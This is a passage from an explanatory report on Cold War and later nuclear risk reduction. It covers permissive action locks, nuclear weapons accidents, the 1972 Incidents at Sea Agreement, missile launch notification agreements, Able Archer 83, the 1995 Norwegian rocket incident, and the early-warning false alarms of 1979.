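Coded locks are easy to confuse with the safety devices that keep a weapon from exploding in a crash or a fire. Both hold open a switch in the arming circuit, but the switches need to close at different times. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, while a coded lock's switch should close soon after a valid order so that the weapon is ready. Sandia therefore kept the two devices separate and did not rely on the lock for safety.

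Three bomber crashes show why safety needed separate work:

- **Goldsboro, North Carolina, January 1961.** A wing failed on a B-52 flying an airborne alert, and two nuclear bombs fell as the aircraft broke up. One came down by parachute with little damage. The other hit the ground and broke apart, and the Air Force never recovered a piece containing uranium. Stevens notes that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs behave better in such a crash. The Air Force took that type of bomb out of service until it had made the change.
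- **Palomares, Spain, January 1966.** A B-52 collided with a tanker while refuelling and dropped four bombs. The conventional explosives in two of them went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over a farming village. Elliott reports that the clean-up removed more than 1,400 tons of contaminated soil.
- **Thule, Greenland, 1968.** A B-52 with a fire on board crashed into the bay. The conventional explosives in all four bombs detonated and contaminated the ice.

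None of these accidents produced a nuclear explosion. The secrecy of a code was irrelevant because nobody was trying to use the bombs. The danger was that impact, fire or stray current could set something off. Later American designs surround the detonation system with a barrier that opens only for a signal an accident is very unlikely to produce. They also include parts that fail early in a fire, so that the weapon can no longer detonate. Explosives that are harder to set off reduce the other risk, that an accident will scatter plutonium. Elliott argues that they would have made Palomares far less severe.

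The two goals could also conflict with readiness. Stevens describes a new, safer bomb that the Air Force put on old F-4 fighters in Europe. The fighters could not send the safety signal in flight, so the Air Force chose to bypass the safety device when loading the bomb. As a result, the bomb stood on alert without one of its two main protections against an accidental nuclear explosion.

One official document, which Blair cites from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968. None caused a nuclear explosion, but that is only partly reassuring. If each accident had carried a 9% chance of one, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all 32 without an explosion. The accidents in fact differed greatly, and engineers had good physical reasons to think the chance was lower, but the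 record alone can't prove that it was.

### Did the locks prevent anything?

No coded lock is publicly known to have stopped someone from using a nuclear weapon. But there were no unauthorised nuclear explosions before or after the locks were introduced, so comparing the two periods can't show whether they reduced the risk. The argument for them is based on how they work, especially how many people could use a weapon with and without them.

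Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people could each fire a nuclear weapon without permission, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk that at least one would do so would be about 1%. If locks cut the number of people to 100, the risk would fall to about 0.01%. The real numbers are unknown, and people may act in groups, but the example shows how much limiting who holds the codes can lower the risk.

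Wiesner told Kennedy from the beginning that a headquarters at any level could hold the codes and, in an emergency, release them to the American custodian in each unit. The weapons would then "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". The government could therefore remove most of the locks' protection whenever it chose, and it was most likely to do so in a crisis, when the danger of unauthorised use was greatest. Even then, the locks would give some protection against a thief or an allied pilot who didn't have the code.

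Coded locks may not stop a commander to whom a president has delegated authority in advance. President Dwight Eisenhower had given senior commanders letters permitting them to order nuclear use in some circumstances. Blair writes that Kennedy's advisers wanted to end the arrangement, but that Kennedy neither renewed nor revoked the letters. During the Cuban missile crisis, General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic forces, believed he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with the president. A lock would not have stopped him if the codes went out with his order, and his crews would have had every reason to think the order was valid. For the same reason, locks do not protect against a president who gives a valid order because of a false warning. Still, delegating authority to a few generals leaves far fewer people able to start a war than leaving every weapon unlocked.

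The locks may also have made it easier to send more weapons abroad. About 500 warheads were in Europe for allied forces when Kennedy took office, and the 1962 plan roughly tripled that number. If the risk rose in proportion to the number of warheads, the locks had to remove more than two-thirds of the risk from each one to lower the total. They probably reduced the danger Agnew saw, that an allied pilot could take off with a usable bomb, by that much, provided the code was kept elsewhere. But the warheads arrived before the locks, so the risk of unauthorised use in Europe probably rose for a time.

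## Did the Incidents at Sea Agreement make naval encounters safer?

A coded lock can't prevent the use of a nuclear weapon when the order is valid, and a fight between two warships could lead to such an order. In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly risked starting such a fight. The Soviet Union was building an ocean-going navy, its ships followed American ones around the world, and both fleets carried nuclear weapons.

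*Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) describes how ships cut across each other's paths to force a turn, pilots flew low over decks, and gunners aimed weapons and radars at the other side in mock attacks. Some crews shone searchlights onto the other ship's bridge. Often they wanted to see how the other navy's equipment performed, or to show that they would not be intimidated. In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them away from an aircraft carrier. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after making several close passes by the carrier USS *Essex*, killing everyone aboard the bomber.

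A collision could kill sailors, but the greater danger was that a captain might mistake a mock attack for a real one and open fire. The two look the same until somebody fires. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, notes that today's American rules require commanders to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, and asks when a fast, low pass demonstrates such intent. If a captain guessed wrong, both governments could have to decide within hours whether a war had begun.

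Chai's closest historical parallel is from 1904, when a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the fog and killed two men. Britain prepared to intercept the fleet, but Russia agreed to put the officers responsible ashore to face a tribunal, and there was no war. So a blunder at sea could bring two powers close to war and still leave their governments a chance to prevent it.

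### What the two navies agreed

The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staff negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions. McKinney (2019), reviewing the historian David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, says that Soviet officials seem to have feared that their own young, inexperienced officers would cause a confrontation.

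The main dispute was over distance. Moscow wanted a fixed limit on how close ships and aircraft could come, while the US Navy wanted general rules of good conduct. The Soviet side gave way on the understanding that it could raise the matter again. The two navies' leaders signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during a summit between Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev. Summaries by the Federation of American Scientists and by Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, list these main rules:

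- Ships keep well clear of each other and do not hinder the other side's formations, especially when ships are launching aircraft or refuelling.
- A ship that is watching another stays far enough away not to endanger or "embarrass" it.
- Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges, and pilots do not perform aerobatics over them.
- Ships use agreed signals when manoeuvring near each other, and warn others when submarines are exercising nearby.
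- Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of anything it plans to do that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Each navy takes its complaints to the other country's naval attaché, the officer who represents that country's navy at its embassy. Delegations from the two navies also meet once a year to review incidents. The first review, in May 1973, produced a protocol in which both sides extended their promise not to simulate attacks to cover non-military ships.

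The agreement had two important gaps. At American insistence, it had no rules for encounters between submarines. It also covered only the high seas, so it did not settle what warships could do in another country's coastal waters.

### The fall from 100 incidents a year to 40

People who call the agreement a success often say it cut incidents from about 100 a year to about 40. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, writes that this happened within two years, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired admiral. Chai cites an older source for what appear to be the same numbers, an article by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones. That version has more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s, and about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983. The later figure came from John Lehman, then secretary of the navy. So the figure of 40 is probably from more than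 a decade after the signing, and "within two years" looks like a mistake that later writers repeated.

The two numbers also probably don't count the same thing, since a "serious" incident need not be the same as a "potentially dangerous" one. Other counts vary widely depending on the definition. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review Incidents at Sea* (2018), Winkler lists a little over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, or about seven a year, far below Lehman's 40. War on the Rocks' *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas* counts some 2,900 incidents between NATO and Russian forces from 2013 to 2020, or about 360 a year, but around 85% of these were aircraft intercepting other aircraft.

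The number of incidents probably did fall. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) also describes a substantial drop in the first decade. But these are American judgements, and McKinney notes that Winkler's book uses almost no Russian sources. Nobody has shown whether Soviet complaints about American captains fell too.

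The agreement may not be the only reason incidents fell. Winkler partly blamed the incidents of the 1960s on the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets close together and was over by 1975. Détente, the improvement in superpower relations in the early 1970s, could also explain a fall by 1974, but it is a poor explanation for a low count in 1982–83, when relations were about as bad as they had been for twenty years. Correcting the date therefore removes the evidence that the rules had a quick effect but makes a lasting one more likely. The end of the Vietnam War is harder to rule out as an explanation, since it would have kept the numbers down in both periods.

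### Why the navies mostly kept to the rules

Better evidence comes from cases where one navy complained and the other changed its behaviour. After a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the channel that the 1972 agreement had set up. The admiral commanding the US Pacific Fleet recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and said that they stopped.

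Both sides changed their behavior. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes Lehman as saying that Soviet harassment stopped after the Americans raised it at a yearly meeting, and that the US Navy changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. Lehman was defending his own navy's work, but he had little reason to invent a US concession.

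Lynn-Jones and Winkler both attribute much of this to naval officers dealing with each other in private. Lynn-Jones reports that the Soviet delegates liked being able to discuss incidents between "brothers at sea". Each navy sent its complaints well before the yearly meeting, so the other had time to investigate. At the meeting, the delegates could compare photographs, charts and ships' logs. Because the talks were private, an admiral could admit a fault without humiliating his country. Winkler, in a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, quotes an American diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish the pilot.

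Both navies also had selfish reasons to cooperate. Warships are expensive, and neither wanted to lose one in a collision. An American delegate thought the Soviet Navy also valued the agreement because no other Soviet service dealt directly with its American counterpart.

The meetings continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet forces of eight violations around one ship, the USS *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow as planned, though it turned down the usual sightseeing.

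### What the rules did not prevent

In October 1973, during Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo says there were no serious incidents and gives the agreement part of the credit. The agreement may have helped captains avoid collisions, but it didn't limit how many ships either government sent or how they were armed. The two fleets could follow every rule and still be in position to attack each other, so a confrontation of that size was dangerous even without a collision.

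Incidents in 1979 and 1984 show more clearly that Pedrozo's claim that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe behaviour for forty years is too strong. *Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves, 1993) reports that Soviet aircraft made more than 30 mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in the Black Sea in August 1979, although the agreement banned mock attacks on the high seas. In February 1984 Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of another destroyer there. The next month, in the Sea of Japan, a Soviet nuclear submarine scraped the bottom of the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* while trying to pass underneath, according to Time's *Too Close an Encounter*.

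The worst confrontation arose from a legal dispute over passage through Soviet territorial waters. The United States held that its warships could pass through peacefully without permission, and sent ships to exercise that right. The Soviet Union allowed such passage only on certain routes, none of them in the Black Sea. When the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* sailed close to Crimea in 1986, Soviet commanders put their Black Sea forces on combat readiness, and a senior Soviet official warned that Soviet forces would shoot next time.

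The same two ships went back on 12 February 1988. A Soviet frigate radioed the *Caron*, "I am authorized to strike," and then hit her side. Another frigate rammed the *Yorktown* and damaged two of her anti-ship missiles. *Caron*'s crew reported the collision as a violation of the agreement, but it happened in waters that the Soviet Union regarded as its own. The Soviet captains rammed the ships deliberately, and the American government had chosen to send the ships into those waters.

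The yearly review did help afterwards. McKinney writes that when a Soviet admiral called the American voyages needlessly provocative that summer, the head of the American delegation agreed and recommended backing off. The two governments settled the dispute in September 1989, when Moscow accepted the right of passage and Washington indicated that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right off the Soviet coast.

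All this makes the effect on the risk of war hard to judge, even if the fall from 100 to 40 was real. Suppose that ten of every hundred incidents carried nine-tenths of the danger. Preventing sixty of the other ninety would lower the danger by only about 7%. The agreement seems to have worked best against careless or overeager captains. It did much less to prevent confrontations that governments had ordered, and a captain acting on orders is less likely to back down.

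### The 1989 agreement and the allied copies

In 1989 the superpowers extended the approach beyond the high seas with the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which also covered land and air forces. It dealt with troops or aircraft that strayed across a border, the dangerous use of lasers, and interference with the other side's command networks. Such interference could raise nuclear risk because a government that suddenly loses contact with its forces may think an attack has started.

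America's allies made their own naval agreements with Moscow. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven, starting with Britain in 1986 and West Germany in 1988. France, Italy and Norway followed in 1989, and Turkey signed with Russia in 2004. The agreements show that other navies thought the idea worth copying, but came too late to explain the fall in incidents before 1983.

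### Would the same rules work with China?

The United States and China already have most of the 1972 provisions in some form. A 1998 agreement set up yearly private consultations on safety at sea. In 2014 the navies of 21 countries around the Pacific, including China's, renewed a commitment to use common signals when they meet unexpectedly. Later that year the American and Chinese defence ministers signed rules that discourage mock attacks.

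Dangerous encounters still continued. One in the South China Sea in 2018 involved the destroyer USS *Decatur*. Afterwards, ISEAS (2018), a research institute in Singapore, asked what use the voluntary signalling code was if navies ignored it in the tense situations it was meant for.

Pedrozo opposes a formal agreement on the 1972 model. He argues that international rules against collisions are already sufficient, and that a special agreement would flatter China's navy, which was not yet a global force. The second argument is now much weaker. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) reports predictions that China's navy will operate worldwide within a decade and become the second most capable.

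His other objections are stronger. Between 2005 and 2009, most of the harassment came from Chinese civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies would not cover. China and the United States also disagree about the law. China claims the right to restrict foreign military activity up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their fleets to move freely across the oceans.

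Winkler still sees a case for an agreement if both countries' leaders back it. The 1972 accord bound both governments, while the agreements with China bind only the defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact. He also regrets that each side now publicises the other's misbehaviour, which makes a Chinese admiral unlikely to admit to bad flying. But he quotes an American admiral, Samuel Paparo, who believed that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If Paparo was right, better rules for captains would not address the main cause. McKinney suggests a political bargain like the 1989 one, though that would be harder to reach in the South China Sea, where China also has territorial claims to defend.

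### The agreement with Russia today

The original agreement was still in force when Winkler wrote about it in late 2023, but it has not kept Russian pilots at a safe distance. In April 2016 Russian jets flew within an estimated 30 feet of the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016). Russia and the United States reaffirmed the agreement that June, but in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea.

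In 2016 the head of the Russian parliament's defence committee repeated the old Soviet complaint that the agreement sets no fixed distances. Moss thinks Washington should consider adding them, because radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure, and a captain would have to guess less about a pilot's intentions. The US Navy still prefers general rules. A fixed limit would make violations easier to prove but might also encourage pilots to fly right up to it.

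## What did advance notice of launches and exercises prevent?

The superpowers tried to reduce the risk of mistaking missile tests and military exercises for attacks by telling each other about them beforehand. For its first few minutes, a test missile can look to a radar or satellite much like one headed for a city, and troops gathering for an exercise look much like troops gathering for an invasion.

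Crews who know that a test is due can check what they see against the announced date, launch area and impact area. Once governments routinely announce their tests, an unannounced launch stands out as a warning.

This second effect has a drawback. Suppose, for illustration, that a country makes 100 test launches a year and has a one in 1,000 chance of attacking in that year. If it announces none of the tests, any launch is about 100,000 times more likely to be a test than an attack. If it announces 99 of them, an unannounced launch is only about 1,000 times more likely to be a test. The other side then has one unexplained launch to assess instead of 100, but that launch is about 100 times more likely to be an attack. If the chance of mistaken retaliation rose in the same proportion, the notices would not lower the overall risk. It probably rises much less, because a single missile would be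 a strange way to begin a nuclear war, and odds of 1,000 to one still strongly favour waiting. But if a notice goes astray, the launch can cause more alarm than it would have if nobody ever gave notice.

A government could also use a false announcement to hide an attack, but a notice of one missile with a stated impact area would do little to hide a first strike, which would need hundreds of missiles flying elsewhere. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) see more danger in the India-Pakistan agreement, which allows several launches in the same five-day window.

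### What governments had to announce

The rules came from separate negotiations over nearly twenty years. Some covered missiles and bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, while others covered armies in Europe and bound the United States, Canada and nearly every European country.

| Agreement | What a government must announce | How early | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Missile launches going beyond its own territory towards the other superpower | No fixed period | The other superpower |
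| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Exercises in Europe with more than 25,000 troops | 21 days | All participating states |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Exercises in Europe with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | All participating states |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | 24 hours | The other superpower |
| Strategic exercises agreement, 1989 | One major exercise a year involving heavy bombers | 14 days | The other superpower |
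| Vienna Document, 1990 (limits lowered in 1992) | Exercises in Europe with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | All participating states |

The 1971 agreement also required each side to tell the other at once about an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, or about unidentified objects detected by its warning systems if they could create a risk of war. But its rule on planned launches did not cover a Soviet test that came down inside the Soviet Union, even though American satellites could see it take off.

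The Helsinki rules were narrow too. They were not legally binding, and the Soviet Union had to announce exercises on its own soil only if they took place within 250 kilometres of its border with another European participant. The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) was much stricter. It covered Soviet territory as far east as the Urals, and it added invitations to foreign observers and a yearly calendar of planned exercises. Governments had to announce exercises of more than 75,000 troops over a year ahead, which made it hard to invent a "routine" exercise of that size during a crisis.

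The Stockholm rules also let a state that doubted another's account demand an inspection. The other state could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year, and the inspectors could be on the ground within 36 hours of the request. American officers carried out the first such inspection near Minsk in August 1987.

### The centres and the launch agreement of 1988

President Ronald Reagan proposed in November 1982 that the superpowers announce all their long-range missile tests, whatever direction they flew in. Alberque and colleagues report that Moscow refused to discuss such measures separately from a full arms treaty, and the treaty talks broke down at the end of 1983.

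Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, led a group that wanted centres in Washington and Moscow to watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the group hoped the centres would also help manage crises and host discussions of nuclear doctrine. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, but these were only secure message offices, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry, for sending the notices that other agreements required. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for narrowing the idea, but CIA reports from the talks suggest that the American side had proposed wider roles and the Soviet side resisted them.

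The launch agreement followed soon after the centres were set up. Negotiators had already drafted notification rules for START, the treaty on long-range weapons, which was still years from completion. In May 1988 the Americans suggested signing the launch rules separately. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the Soviets agreed on a Sunday and handed over a draft very similar to the American one. The foreign ministers signed the agreement that Tuesday, 31 May.

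The notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay needs no new message. For a launch at sea, the notice need only give the general area, which keeps the submarine's exact position secret. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), signed in 1989, uses the same centres.

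The 1988 agreement could have prevented alarms like the one in March 1980, when a Soviet submarine fired four missiles near the Kuril Islands during a training exercise. American sensor readings suggested that one was heading for the United States, and officials held a conference to assess the threat before deciding that it was not an attack. The agreement would have required at least a day's notice of the launches. It could not have prevented the better-known false alarms of 1979 to 1983, which came from faults in the warning systems when no missile was in the air.

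### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff in Western Europe practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Tensions were already high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September and NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Europe. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that Soviet officials misread NATO's communications as a sign that the United States was ready to launch a real strike, and that Soviet forces raised their readiness in response.

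Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The case that they were seriously alarmed rests largely on a secret 1990 review, declassified in 2015, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which oversees intelligence work for the White House. The board concluded that Soviet fears had been genuine and that American intelligence had failed to see them. It cited unusual steps by Soviet forces, including preparing nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland.

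The historian Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Soviet allies, argues that there was no war scare. In his view, Soviet intelligence followed Able Archer closely, knew that it was an exercise, and took the usual precautions for a rival's exercise nearby.

The main question is why Soviet commanders readied their aircraft. They may have expected an attack, or they may have thought one very unlikely but wanted to be safe. Records of what the top Soviet leaders believed that week would help settle this, but the public evidence is thin. It is stronger for real anxiety in parts of the Soviet armed forces and intelligence services than for the popular story that the Kremlin nearly launched.

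Advance notice of Able Archer would probably have made little difference. The Helsinki rules covered exercises with large numbers of troops in the field, and Able Archer was a headquarters exercise with few, so NATO had no duty to announce it. NATO also held it every autumn, and Soviet intelligence was expecting it. Anything alarming would have been new that year, such as changes to the format of messages, and a notice giving only the date and number of troops would not have explained that. The later agreements would not have required notice of Able Archer either. It would have fallen below the Stockholm limits, and the 1989 agreement requires notice of only one bomber exercise a year.

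The crises of 1983 may plausibly have built support for the risk reduction centres, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov claim. But Reagan's proposals and the work of the senators' group both began before Able Archer, so that exercise could at most have added to an effort already under way.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket, a Black Brant XII. Russian warning crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

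The scientists followed the usual procedure and told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch beforehand. Nobody has explained why the notice never reached the defence ministry or the crews watching the radar, who had to judge what the rocket was without knowing that its launch had been announced.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov call this perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls so far. They write that Yeltsin put strategic forces on high alert, and that he and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a launch. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time. His account needs some caution, because he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to look firmly in command. The same mistake would have been more dangerous in the autumn of 1983. This time a launch was unlikely, because relations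 with Washington were fairly good, only one rocket was in the air, and it soon became clear that it was not heading for Russia.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have arrived if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian risk reduction centre. It would at least have gone to the right ministry first. But the 1988 agreement covered only American and Russian strategic missiles, so it didn't apply to Norway or its rocket. Even if Norway could have used the centre, someone there would still have had to pass the message to the radar crews in time.

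The incident encouraged Washington and Moscow to agree on a more ambitious measure in 2000, a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share what each country's warning system was detecting. The center would have helped with faulty sensors as well as missing notices, because a false signal on one side's system would probably not appear on the other's. The two governments never opened it. Alberque and colleagues blame disputes over American missile defences, along with arguments about funding, tax and legal liability.

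### How many notices passed, and how well governments kept the rules

The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. By its tenth anniversary it had handled 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements. The 2010 New START treaty alone produced more than 25,000 notifications. Staff test the line every two hours.

Message totals are weak evidence about false alarms. In 2022 the American centre sent and received almost 5,000 messages. About 2,100 came under New START and 1,600 under the Vienna Document, but the published figures do not count messages under the 1988 launch agreement separately. Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept that the volume of messages does not by itself show that the risk fell, but they argue that it shows the channel is quick and reliable, which matters if either side needs it for something urgent.

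On 11 September 2001, the United States raised its military alert after the terrorist attacks, while the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. The deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow about the higher alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia." Such a message could prevent a misreading, though the danger was small that day. President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush, and he was offering help.

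Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption in the launch notices since 1988. Most of the compliance record is confidential, so they rely partly on the fact that neither Washington nor Moscow has publicly accused the other of a breach. That is reasonable evidence, since the two governments have readily accused each other of breaking other agreements.

Other countries' records are worse. India and Pakistan have had a launch notification agreement since 2005, but each complains that the other has failed to announce some tests. The agreement also leaves out cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired one that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India couldn't have announced an accident in advance, but it didn't use its hotlines to explain afterward either. It publicly acknowledged the launch 48 hours later.

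### Do governments drop the rules when they need them most?

Critics of confidence-building measures say that governments keep them while relations are good and abandon them when relations worsen. Some historical evidence supports this. Moscow rejected separate launch notices in the tense years of 1982 and 1983 and accepted them in 1988, when the danger was already receding. Kulesa, Frear and Raynova (2016), in *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, likewise expected new or updated multilateral agreements to remain difficult while Russia and the West were at odds.

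The Vienna Document failed in 2022, as critics would predict. On 10 February Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used it to ask Belarus for details of an exercise with Russian forces, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Vienna Document*. Russia's ambassador to Belarus said the forces were below the limit for notification and there was "nothing to worry about". NATO had estimated the Russian force at about 30,000, more than three times the limit. Two weeks later Russian troops invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarus. The American centre received 1,561 Vienna Document messages in 2022, up from 1,253 in 2021, so more messages did not mean that states were sharing the most important information.

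The rules worked in one sense, because Russia's failure to answer clearly was itself a warning. But it added little, since American intelligence had been publicly predicting an invasion for weeks.

The launch agreement has lasted much better. Russia suspended New START in February 2023 but said it would keep announcing its missile launches. In November 2024 it told Washington before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, so the notice made Washington less likely to mistake the attack for something worse.

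The difference probably depends on what a government must give up under each agreement. A launch notice reveals little that a satellite wouldn't detect a day later, and a country testing a missile gains nothing by frightening its rival into retaliating. But a government preparing an invasion gains by hiding the size of its army. The critics are therefore mostly right about deliberate attacks, which notices can't prevent anyway, but mostly wrong about false alarms.

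Even so, governments do not fully trust notices in a crisis. When Putin announced a special alert for his nuclear forces at the start of the 2022 invasion, the United States postponed a test of an intercontinental missile. It could have announced the test as usual, but evidently thought it safer not to launch.

### What still operated in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but the 1988 and 1989 agreements do not depend on it. In August, Russia's foreign ministry said that Russia and the United States still exchanged launch notices, according to the Russian broadcaster RT.

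A wider arrangement, the Hague Code of Conduct, dates from 2002 and has 145 member states. They promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance, though the code sets no deadline for the notices. Russia suspended its notices in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any, and the United States began sending them in 2010. Delegations from 74 states registered for the yearly meeting in May 2026, according to *HCOC Newsletter 7* (2026).

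China has not joined the code, although it has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009. It notified the United States of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in 2024. In July 2026 it fired a submarine-launched missile into the Pacific, and the State Department complained that the warning came only a few hours ahead and gave too few details, according to an account of the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). Forty-one governments issued the statement in August, and Finland's Foreign Ministry published it. The statement asks every country that launches ballistic missiles to give at least 24 hours' notice. China's ambassador dismissed it as political and said China's notices were voluntary.

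On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks. A launch notification agreement between the United States and China, like the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, would be a modest place to start. The 1988 agreement took only a few days to finish once both countries wanted it.

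## Does taking nuclear weapons off alert make war less likely?

Advance notice of a launch can help the crew that sees a real missile identify it, but it doesn't help when a warning system reports missiles that don't exist. Leaders then mainly need time to check the report. A government can give them that time by making its weapons slower to fire, which specialists call de-alerting. If missiles can leave within minutes of an order, leaders can launch them in response to a false report, but not if the missiles need a day of preparation.

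### Thirty minutes

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, set out how American officers would have used the half hour or so before a Soviet long-range missile landed. The two senators were investigating a run of false alarms, which is also the subject of the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). Together, the two accounts give this rough timeline:

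| Time after launch | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| First minutes | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors |
| Next few minutes | Officers at four command posts compare the data, and the head of NORAD, the American–Canadian warning command, judges whether there is a threat |
| About 15 minutes | Radars in the far north detect the missiles themselves |
| Remaining minutes | The president has three to seven minutes to decide, and any missiles he orders to fire must leave before the attack lands |
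| About 30 minutes | Soviet warheads land |

Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so something that causes a false alarm in one will rarely cause one in the other. But the radars can't confirm a long-range attack until about half the missiles' flight time has passed.

Missiles fired from submarines near the coast would leave much less time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, an assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A West Coast radar had mistaken an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine's missile, and had reported "with high confidence" that it would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, noted that the rules said the duty officer should have included Brzezinski and the defence secretary in the call. According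 to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the experience made Odom wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

Because silo missiles are vulnerable, presidents face pressure to launch on warning, though nothing forces them to. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American planners adopted an option to launch while under attack. Before then, they had put more weight on confirming that an attack was real. According to the Arms Control Association, the American and Russian presidents can still choose to retaliate before anyone has confirmed a nuclear attack.

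American officers often dealt with doubtful signals. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences, about two a week, held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the same period, four alarms reached the second stage, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None reached the third stage, which would have brought in the president.

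### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. Software that simulated an attack had fed its data to the live displays. Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, say a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. But in a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander said four months of tests had not reproduced the fault. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

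Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. In an explanation forwarded by Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote that officers noticed contradictions within a minute, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. They dismissed the alarm in under six minutes, and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes to dismiss the alarm.

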